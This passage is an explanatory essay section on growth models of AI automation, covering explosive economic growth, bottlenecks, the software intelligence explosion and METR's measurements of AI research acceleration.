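where Y is output, A technology, K capital and L the number of workers. The exponents are roughly the shares of income that go to capital and labour. If the number of workers is fixed, doubling the capital raises output by only 23%.

Now suppose that an AI worker can replace a person at every task. Doubling both capital and AI workers then doubles output. If the economy divides its investment in the most productive way (30% to capital and 70% to AI workers), the two grow together. We can count them as a single stock of machines, M, and write

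Y = a·A·M

The constant a is larger if AI workers are cheaper. If people invest a fraction s of output each year, and a fraction δ of the machines wears out, machines and output both grow at the rate

g = s·a·A − δ

With fixed technology this rate is constant, so growth is exponential. It can still be much faster than today's growth, because births no longer limit the number of workers.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated this rate from the cost of computing. They assumed that software could one day match a person with 10^15 calculations per second, one estimate of what the brain performs. Chips with that capacity cost about $15,000 when they wrote. Under these assumptions, if people invested 20% of output, the economy would grow by about 30% a year without any new ideas. They and Davidson both use 30% a year as the threshold for "explosive" growth.

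The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If matching a person takes ten times as much computing, the same formula gives 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out the cost of robot bodies and treat wear and tear as negligible. If machines wore out at 30% a year, investing 20% of output would only just replace them. Growth of 30% would then require investing 40% of output, which some East Asian countries have managed. However, the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which would raise the estimate.

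Doubling a population doubles output without making anyone richer, but if AI workers don't consume, all the extra output has to go to the same number of people. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could make fast growth harder, but reply that giving everyone the living standard of the richest would already multiply output many times over, without any new technology.

### When growth becomes hyperbolic

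Growth speeds up if technology also improves. Suppose machines do all production while technology improves by a fixed 1% a year. If s·a·A starts at 10% and δ is 5%, output grows by 6% a year. About 70 years later, A has doubled and output grows by 16% a year. The growth rate keeps rising, but output does not become infinite at any finite date.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) call this a Type I explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. A Type II explosion, which does have a blow-up date, can happen if machines also do the research.

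To find the condition for hyperbolic growth, write output as

Y = A·M^d

The exponent d measures how strongly output depends on things that output can buy. It is 1 if production needs only machines, and lower if it also needs land or another fixed resource. Suppose that output grows at a steady rate g. The machines then grow at g too, and so does research effort, because machines now do the research. In the equation for ideas, technology grows r times as fast as research effort, where r is the returns to research. The growth rates must therefore satisfy

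g = r·g + d·g

This is possible only if r + d equals 1. Growth is hyperbolic if r + d is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition. It also matches the condition for a Malthusian economy, where r had to exceed the land share, which is 1 − d.

Bloom and colleagues' main estimate of r for the United States is 0.32, so d has to be above 0.68 for growth to accelerate. If machines could do everything and no fixed resource mattered, d would be 1 and any positive r would be enough. Growth would then accelerate even if ideas kept getting harder to find, because the number of researchers would rise faster than the difficulty.

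| Who does production | What happens to technology | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people, with machines | Fixed | Fades to zero |
| Machines alone | Fixed | Exponential, possibly fast |
| Machines alone | Improves at a steady rate | Superexponential, no blow-up date |
| Machines alone | Improves through research by machines | Hyperbolic |

Full automation isn't always necessary. In another of Aghion and colleagues' examples, machines do a share m of production tasks and a share q of research tasks. In the notation used here, growth is hyperbolic if

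q·r + m > 1

With r at 0.32, machines would have to do about 76% of the tasks in both production and research, or 68% of production if they did all the research. (Phil Trammell later found a mistake in the published proof and supplied a correct one.) But the example assumes that more of one task can fairly easily make up for a shortage of another, which critics of the explosive forecasts dispute.

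These models also leave open how machines learn new tasks. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, assume that machines learn from data that economic activity generates. A law firm's past cases, for example, can train an AI system to handle new ones. In their model, if the amount of capital is fixed, automation is slow in the long run, and people keep a long tail of tasks that they still do more cheaply than machines.

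Investment changes the result because more machines generate more data, the data make each machine more productive, and the higher output pays for more machines. In effect, A rises as some power of output, so the growth rate does too, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens even if extra data bring steeply diminishing returns.

Their theorem shows that an explosion doesn't require human researchers or even a separate research sector. But it assumes that enough data will eventually make machines competitive with people at every task, and that data never go out of date. It doesn't estimate how many years the process would take.

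### Bottlenecks

The strongest objection is that some tasks may stay scarce while machines make everything else cheap. Suppose that output is the harmonic mean of ten equally important tasks:

Y = 10/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

where each x is the amount of one task that gets done. If every x is 1, output is 1. Now let machines make nine of the tasks free, so that people can have unlimited amounts of them. Nine of the terms in the bracket fall to zero, and output rises to 10. Making 90% of tasks free has raised output only tenfold, because everything now depends on the tenth.

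The people who used to do the other nine tasks could move to the tenth. If they were all equally good at it, ten times as much of it would get done, and output would rise to 100, as it does in Erdil and Besiroglu's version of this example.

| Share of tasks made free | Output if nobody changes task | Output if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
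| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Even a limited gain could cause explosive growth for a while. A tenfold rise in output requires growth of 26% a year if it happens over a decade, but less than 5% a year if it takes fifty years. Either way, growth then falls back to the pace at which the remaining tasks improve.

Most of the gain also comes late. Suppose machines make another 1% of all tasks free each year, and nobody changes task. Output grows by 1% in the first year and takes 50 years to double. In the 99th year alone, it doubles from 50 to 100 times its starting level. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that gradual automation would still end in explosive growth, provided machines can eventually do everything.

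The same arithmetic can explain why two centuries of automation have produced steady growth. If people keep moving to the remaining tasks, output is inversely proportional to the square of the share of tasks that people do. If that share falls by 1% of its value each year, output grows by about 2% a year. Aghion and colleagues describe such an economy, which gets ever closer to full automation without its growth speeding up. Its growth depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

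The tightness of a bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The harmonic mean has an elasticity of 0.5. When the elasticity is near zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, and at 1 or above, no single task can limit output.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an elasticity of 0.3. They calculate that if AI did all the work of today's software with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than 2%, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. If AI did the same for cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. In the cognitive-work case, an elasticity of 0.5 would raise the gain to 50%, and with 0.75 output would more than triple.

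Those figures assume that nobody whose work AI takes over moves to the remaining tasks. If these workers and their equipment could move freely, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula would give a gain of nearly 80% in the cognitive case, even with an elasticity of 0.3. The actual gain is probably somewhere in between, since a lawyer can't become an electrician overnight but could within a few years.

### How slowly could weak links give way?

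Jones and Tonetti also built a model, based on the history of American industry, in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. They estimate that machines in the private business sector have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most productivity growth came from handing more tasks to machines. If automation had stopped in 1950 but existing machines had kept improving, at least 87% of the growth since then would have been lost.

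This helps explain a puzzle from an essay by Charles Jones, described in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Faster calculation did little for the tasks that computers couldn't do.

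In one of two futures that Jones and Tonetti simulated, machines across the economy keep improving at their historical pace. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. For about 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always have to do 3% of them.

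In the other future, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. B is about 1.06 here, so the simple formula 1/(B·g) would put the blow-up only 23 years after the start, but weak links delay it to about 40 years.

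The weakest part of this work is its measure of past automation. Nobody has recorded which tasks machines took over and when, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to research it. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The fast scenario also starts with growth at about twice its actual long-run rate, so its dates are best read as illustrations.

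In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor replies that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the two camps disagree largely because economists believe bottlenecks are a serious constraint. But Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once machines can do every task, so the remaining disagreement is about how long it will take to automate the last ones.

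Their examples of tasks likely to need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. All three require physical presence, so automating them depends at least as much on progress in robotics as on progress in reasoning. History may be a poor guide to how fast AI will automate work, because most past machines did one job each, while a single AI system can do many. But electricity and computers also had many uses, and neither removed the weak links.

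Some tasks may still require people because customers want a person to do them. Chess programs beat every human player, but audiences still pay to watch humans compete. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if people had to do a quarter of all tasks, with an elasticity of one third, output could still rise eightfold. Output would only double if no workers moved from the automated tasks to the ones that still required people.

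### Construction, regulation and the choice to consume

An economy also has to build its AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. The feedback loop would therefore have to start with years of building chip factories, power stations and robots.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that such delays would not matter much, but the effect seems large on their own figures. If investment takes a little over three years on average to become working machines, growth of 30% a year falls to about 18.5%. That would still be faster than China's growth during its long boom, which was around 10% a year and about 15% at its fastest, but it would no longer count as explosive.

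Land, energy or some other resource could also become the new bottleneck. Growth sped up about 30-fold between the farming era and the industrial one, and Erdil and Besiroglu count one bottleneck during that acceleration, the limit on population growth. From that one case, a simple rule for rare events gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold again. They think the actual risk is lower, because energy use and built-up land could each expand about a hundredfold or more. One case is very little to base an estimate on, but it does show that a long acceleration can meet an unexpected obstacle.

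Governments could slow the loop by restricting the training of AI systems, or create a bottleneck by requiring a person in every courtroom and hospital. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such limits would last, because a country that lifted them would gain so much. They point to England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got around the bans, and England had repealed them by the 1840s. But England was trying to keep its technology from rivals while using it freely at home, so the case is weaker evidence about countries that limit their own use of AI.

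People might also prefer to spend the extra output. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, as in most others, households choose their saving so that consumption grows at the rate

(i − ρ)/θ

where i is the return on investment and ρ measures impatience. The number θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If i is 30% and ρ is 2%, consumption grows by 28% a year when θ is 1, but by only 7% when θ is 4. People who expect to be rich soon anyway have less reason to save. This can keep exponential growth moderate. It can't stop the explosion in Farboodi and colleagues' model, where the return on investment itself rises without limit.

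Aghion and colleagues raise a related problem with incentives. A company invests in an invention because it expects to profit before a better one replaces it. If AI shortened that period to almost nothing, and each invention still needed some human research, nobody would pay for that research and innovation would slow down.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the chance that each of nine objections would prevent explosive growth.

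| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs that are slow to expand | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | 10–33% |
| AI systems that are too hard to align with what people want | 10–33% |
| Official statistics that miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research that is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| A preference for human work | 1–10% |
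| The failure of earlier technologies to accelerate growth | 1–10% |
| Fundamental physical limits | 1–10% |

If the nine were independent, the chance that none of them would prevent explosive growth would be between about 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the chance is higher because the nine overlap, with several depending on the same elasticity. They consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not (33–66%) if AI that can do most or all human work arrives this century. They report that Davidson put the chance at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI. These estimates are judgements, and the difference between them is small compared with the uncertainty in each.

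### Is an acceleration visible yet?

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether an economic singularity is approaching. If machines are starting to replace labour throughout the economy, productivity growth should be speeding up, and a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

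Productivity growth still shows no clear acceleration. In Jones and Tonetti's data, it averaged 1.2% a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. Productivity in the computer industry grew 12.8% a year from 1987, without a matching rise in productivity growth across the whole economy. Growth in American incomes and world output hasn't sped up either.

Capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, which is the direction needed to pass Nordhaus's test. But most of that period came before today's AI systems, and other changes, such as greater market power for large companies, could also have raised the share.

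These signs may not give much warning. In Aghion and colleagues' model, capital's share can settle at about a third even as machines take over nearly every task. In Jones and Tonetti's slow future, an economy that will eventually explode looks almost the same for decades as one that won't. Their fast future is easier to check because growth exceeds 6% by 2030.

Many economists expect little change in the near term. Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates from 2024 of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth over a decade. Daron Acemoglu estimated less than 0.1 percentage points, which would leave output less than 1% higher after ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated 0.7 points, or about 7% over the decade. In a survey that Davidson cites, all the experts thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less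 than 5% a year, but nobody had asked them about advanced AI.

| Forecast | Assumption about AI | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Gradual use over ten years | Adds less than 0.1 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Gradual use over ten years | Adds 0.7 points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow future | Machines improve at their historical pace | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast future | All machines improve as they have in computing | Growth of nearly 10% by 2040 |
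| Bayesian Investor | Earlier automation | Growth of at least 30% by 2040 |

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, attribute most of this range to differences in how capable forecasters expect AI to become. AI researchers tend to assume it will match people at almost any intellectual task, and most economists don't. The low forecasts are based only on what recent models such as GPT-4 could do. On one measure of general ability across ten kinds of thinking, GPT-4 scored 27% in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57% two years later.

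The low forecasts could therefore be right about the AI they describe but still be a poor guide to the 2030s. They don't contradict the theory of accumulable labour, which applies only once machines can do nearly everything. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers an acceleration "distinctly possible", but expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

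## Could AI research speed itself up, and how far?

A faster economy built on AI workers would need new chip factories, power stations and robots, but a narrower feedback loop could start sooner, inside AI research. AI systems would improve AI software, such as the methods for training a model and the code that runs it. With better software, the same chips can support more research, which improves the software again.

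In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The term "software intelligence explosion" now refers to a version that runs on a fixed stock of chips.

Most models of this loop track efficiency, meaning how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. Ord points out that they therefore describe an explosion in the amount of labour and give little information about how intelligent each worker becomes. He treats them as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

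### When does the loop accelerate?

The models start from the equation for ideas in semi-endogenous growth theory:

dA/dt = c·E^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency and E is research effort. While people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies hire. Once AI does all of it, a fixed stock of chips can run a number of researchers proportional to A, so E = k·A. Putting this into the equation gives

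dA/dt = c·k^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is hyperbolic growth with a scale effect B of λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. But the next percentage improvement is 2^β times as hard to find. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

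This threshold is higher than the one for a Malthusian economy, where r only had to exceed the land share. A 1% improvement in software efficiency supports 1% more AI researchers, while in Kremer's example a 1% improvement in technology fed 3% more people. If r were 0.32, as Bloom and colleagues' main estimate implies for the American economy, the loop would fade. The threshold would be lower if revenue from better AI also paid for more chips, as in the economy-wide loop.

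Full automation would speed up research at first even if r were below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI systems today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. With r at 0.73 and β at 1.01, the faster pace would then halve each time software became about 12 times as efficient.

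### How large is r?

When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Estimating r requires historical data from a single field on how much less computing researchers needed each year to get the same result, and how much work went into finding those reductions.

Chan and colleagues drew on estimates by Ho and Whitfill ("The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments", 2025, for the research group Epoch AI) and on a 2026 analysis, by Davidson and three co-authors, of the feedback between different kinds of research. According to Dong Jing's 2026 article on the paper for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, Chan and colleagues cite historical data from three subfields of AI research, which give central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9.

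*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes its main values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, from the same paper, so r is about 1.39 and B is 0.39. One estimate that Chan and colleagues cite has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which includes both a loop that fades and one that explodes within a year.

The next table shows how much the results depend on r if β stays at 1.01, AI does all the research, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months.

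| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months for ten doublings | Months until blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 121% | 123 | Never |
| 1.0 | 100% | 45 | Never |
| 1.2 | 87% | 26 | 34 |
| 1.39 | 76% | 18 | 19 |
| 1.9 | 53% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 2.09 | 46% | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The value of 1.40 for λ is surprising because growth economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the loop would narrowly fail to accelerate.

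The ratio r may be more reliable than λ and β individually. Past steady growth determines only r, so a lower λ would normally come with a lower β. With λ = 1 and the same r, β would be 0.72 and B would be 0.28. Growth would still accelerate, but less sharply.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that efficiency gains alone are not enough for an intelligence explosion. His model divides research into tasks. More capable AI can take over a larger share of them, while more efficient AI does more work on the tasks it has already taken over. With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

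Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that capability is probably improving fast enough for an explosion and that efficiency is at the borderline. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in that result. Thorstad's complaint that runaway growth rests on weak assumptions is harder to maintain now that people are measuring those assumptions, but the measurements don't yet show whether AI research is past the threshold.

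### From r to a date

A doubling time of 4.5 months corresponds to a growth rate g of about 15.4% a month. With B = 0.39, the formula 1/(B·g) gives a blow-up after 16.65 months. The first doubling then takes slightly less than 4.5 months, because growth is already speeding up. If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, the blow-up comes after 19 months.

Chan and colleagues also arrive at about 17 months, but as the total time for nine doublings of software efficiency, each taking 76% as long as the one before. By the end, software is 512 times as efficient and progress is about 11 times as fast as at the start. Dong describes that pace as a year of today's progress in about five weeks.

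Li and colleagues then add chance by modeling improvements as separate discoveries that arrive at random times, and more often as software gets better. Whether an explosion happens still depends only on whether r is above 1, but its date becomes uncertain, and more so when each discovery is larger. If each discovery improves efficiency by 1%, the explosion has a 90% chance of falling between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each one doubles efficiency, the 90% range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

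The uncertainty about r matters more. Li and colleagues used a distribution for r that matches the interval from 0.73 to 2.09 and gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median time to blow-up is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. When r is barely above 1, the blow-up is so slow that other changes would overtake it.

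They call all these numbers illustrations, not forecasts of AI development. The model assumes that AI already does all the research, that r never changes, and that computing power and data impose no limits of their own. The 17 months would start only once AI did all the research.

Suppose that, in their model, each discovery doubles efficiency and a safety measure takes twelve months to put in place. To have a 95% chance of finishing before the blow-up, people would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. The example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so they would already be too late to have that chance.

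### Each trip around the loop takes time

The equation treats the loop as continuous, so that any gain in efficiency immediately helps to find the next one. Ord's main objection is that real improvements go around the loop in steps. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel back, which is too short to notice. In AI research, a step can last months or years, because someone has to design, train and deploy the next system before it can contribute.

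Ord calls the length of a step the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so growth can't reach infinity by that date, however large the steps are.

Suppose that each new AI system takes six months to build and that efficiency is squared every time, starting from 2.

| Months elapsed | Efficiency | Gain in the last step | Average doubling time during the step (months) |
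|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | – |
| 6 | 4 | 2 times | 6 |
| 12 | 16 | 4 times | 3 |
| 18 | 256 | 16 times | 1.5 |
| 24 | 65,536 | 256 times | 0.75 |

The doubling time halves with every step, as in the hyperbolic example with B = 1. Efficiency is just 16 after 12 months and stays finite at every later date, although someone who saw only the doubling times might calculate a blow-up at 12 months. The growth is double exponential, as in Ord's equation dA/dt = A·log A.

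That equation could also arise without any delay. If A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to log A, perhaps because they learn a little from each other, then total progress is proportional to A·log A. Ord considers this a narrow case, since duplicated work or harder ideas could easily slow growth below that rate. But once the loop has a minimum generation time, increasing returns normally produce superexponential growth with no blow-up date.

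He proves that a blow-up requires capability to grow without limit and generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, as the halving gaps between technologies did. If both conditions hold, capability blows up even if each step adds the same amount. If the generation times add up to an infinite total, there is no blow-up, however much each step adds.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a delay to the continuous equation. New software takes a fixed time D to deploy, so today's research effort depends on the software that existed a time D ago. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents a blow-up. During each period of length D, the size of the workforce depends only on software that existed when the period began, so it can't grow without limit within that period.

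Even with a delay of three months and r at 1.39, growth approaches a pattern in which the logarithm of efficiency doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that was 100 times as efficient as at first would be 10,000 times as efficient 6.4 months later, and 100 million times after another 6.4. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

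He thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely. Some loops are very short. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, for example, but such loops would soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same. Better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. He expects growth to speed up while automation shortens the loop, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. A company's generation time would then be one of the most useful things to track.

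### Is AI research already speeding up?

AI does a growing share of the work at the leading AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Li and colleagues report that in mid-August AI agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked.

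Neither figure measures research effort as the equation defines it. A day of an agent's work may contribute much less than a day of a researcher's, and the remaining tasks may be bottlenecks, as in the wider economy.

Asking staff how much faster they work has not settled the matter either. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the company's employee survey to be weak evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge such speedups.

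The best available measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

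*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration.

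Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An index score also has no natural scale. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, where linear progress is equivalent to exponential growth in the odds of winning. Gaining twice as many points a year need not mean twice as much progress in any other sense.

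The speed-up is good evidence that AI can increase research effort, but much weaker evidence about r. Doubling the pace requires only 64% more effort if λ is 1.4, and four times as much effort if λ is 0.5. In both cases, the pace could double whether r was above or below 1, because AI was taking over more of the work. To estimate r, we would need to know whether progress keeps accelerating once AI's share of the work stops rising.

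Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Knowing r would settle whether it compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This is some evidence for a high r, but a shortage of computing power might appear only after AI had made research labour abundant.

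Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company meets if AI drives progress at about twice the earlier pace, or if the company expects it to. Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Four days later, in an amended securities filing, the company agreed that it had met the threshold, but because of what it expected from future models.

Li and colleagues calculated how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. They made the task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer sees every discovery as it happens, knows the original pace, and knows exactly how much each discovery would speed up the next if growth were accelerating. The table shows how long the observer needs to get the chance of error down to 5%, using the same values as before.

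| Improvement from each discovery | Discoveries needed | Average months until detection | Average months left before blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Even this ideal observer would notice the acceleration only near the end if progress came in a few large steps rather than many small ones. Real observers see occasional model releases and noisy benchmark scores, and they don't know the original pace or the size of the acceleration. Ord adds that measurements over a limited range can't prove or rule out a coming blow-up, because whether one happens depends on returns at levels nobody has reached.

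### Computing power and the limits of software

Applied to AI research, the S-curve argument is that progress could level off because AI systems doing research need chips for experiments as well as for thinking, and because software can't improve forever. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) discusses the computing power needed for experiments and the time it takes to train new systems as possible obstacles.

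A small change to the equation shows why computing power matters. Let research effort be

E = W^a·X^(1−a)

where W is the number of AI researchers, X is the number of experiments they can run, and a measures how much the researchers matter. If software gets more efficient but the number of experiments stays fixed, effort rises only as A^a. The loop then accelerates only if a·r is above 1. With r at 1.39, a has to be above 0.72.

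If efficiency gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs, the number of experiments rises along with the number of researchers and the threshold returns to r = 1. Eth and Davidson's answer depends on this assumption. According to Forethought's summary of their paper, better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. The argument works best for tests on small models. A technique that helps a small model may fail on a large one, and if each new system has to be larger than the last, the decisive experiments may not need less compute.

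Computing power also complicates the estimates of r. As an invented example, suppose efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles and the computing power for experiments quadruples. If the gains come entirely from researchers, r is about 1.6. If researchers and experiments matter equally, r is about 1.06, and with a fixed number of experiments, a·r is only 0.53. The same history would then be consistent with either an explosion or a loop that fades. Deliberately varying researchers' computing power would distinguish between these possibilities better than collecting more historical data.

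Even if the loop accelerates at first, r has to fall below 1 eventually, because there are physical limits to how much a computer can do. Ord lists several limits that growth might reach sooner, including the best that neural networks can achieve and a lack of training data on some subjects. Much recent progress has relied on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and progress might stall where no such check exists. For a hyperbola with a ceiling and a B of 0.39, the percentage growth rate starts to fall at 28% of the ceiling, less than two doublings below it.

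Nobody knows how far away the ceiling is. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from software and chips combined. These estimates are judgements, but they suggest a large but limited surge, so a high r is compatible with an S-curve.

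People could also slow the loop by choice, as they did with population. Li and colleagues consider a company that moves part of its AI workforce from improving capabilities to other work, such as safety. Moving a fixed share only delays the blow-up. If λ is 1.40, moving half the workforce makes the blow-up take 2.6 times as long, or about 44 months in the example. To turn the explosion into exponential growth, the company would have to keep raising the share it moves, to 47% once software had become ten times as efficient and 85% once it had become a thousand times as efficient. Competition would make that hard to sustain.

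### Does the long-run record apply to this loop?

Kremer's model and the software model use the same equation for ideas, and in both, better technology supports more researchers. So the record of long-run growth is some evidence that such a loop can keep accelerating through many doublings. But we can't infer from it whether the software loop would, because the threshold for acceleration is different.

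Kremer's calibration, with ψ at 1.2 and β at 0.6, gives an r of 2, which would be enough for software progress to accelerate. Roodman's B of 0.55, with a land share of one third and λ equal to 1, implies an r of about 0.74. That was enough for a Malthusian economy to accelerate for thousands of years, but software progress with the same returns would slow down. Both estimates rest on the assumption that the feedback caused the acceleration. They also describe farming, crafts and industry, where returns may be a poor guide to those in AI research, so they are only an analogy for the value of r in software.

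Generation time is another difference. Children take decades to grow up, so by Ord's argument population could never have become infinite, even if people had kept having large families. A smooth hyperbola still fitted the totals from the early nineteenth century to the late twentieth, because for most of that time population took much longer than a generation to double. By 1963, when growth peaked, it was doubling in about 30 years, roughly one generation. The AI example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and training a new system already takes months. Its doubling time would therefore be close to its generation time from the start, as population's was by 1963, so a hyperbola might describe it for only a few doublings.
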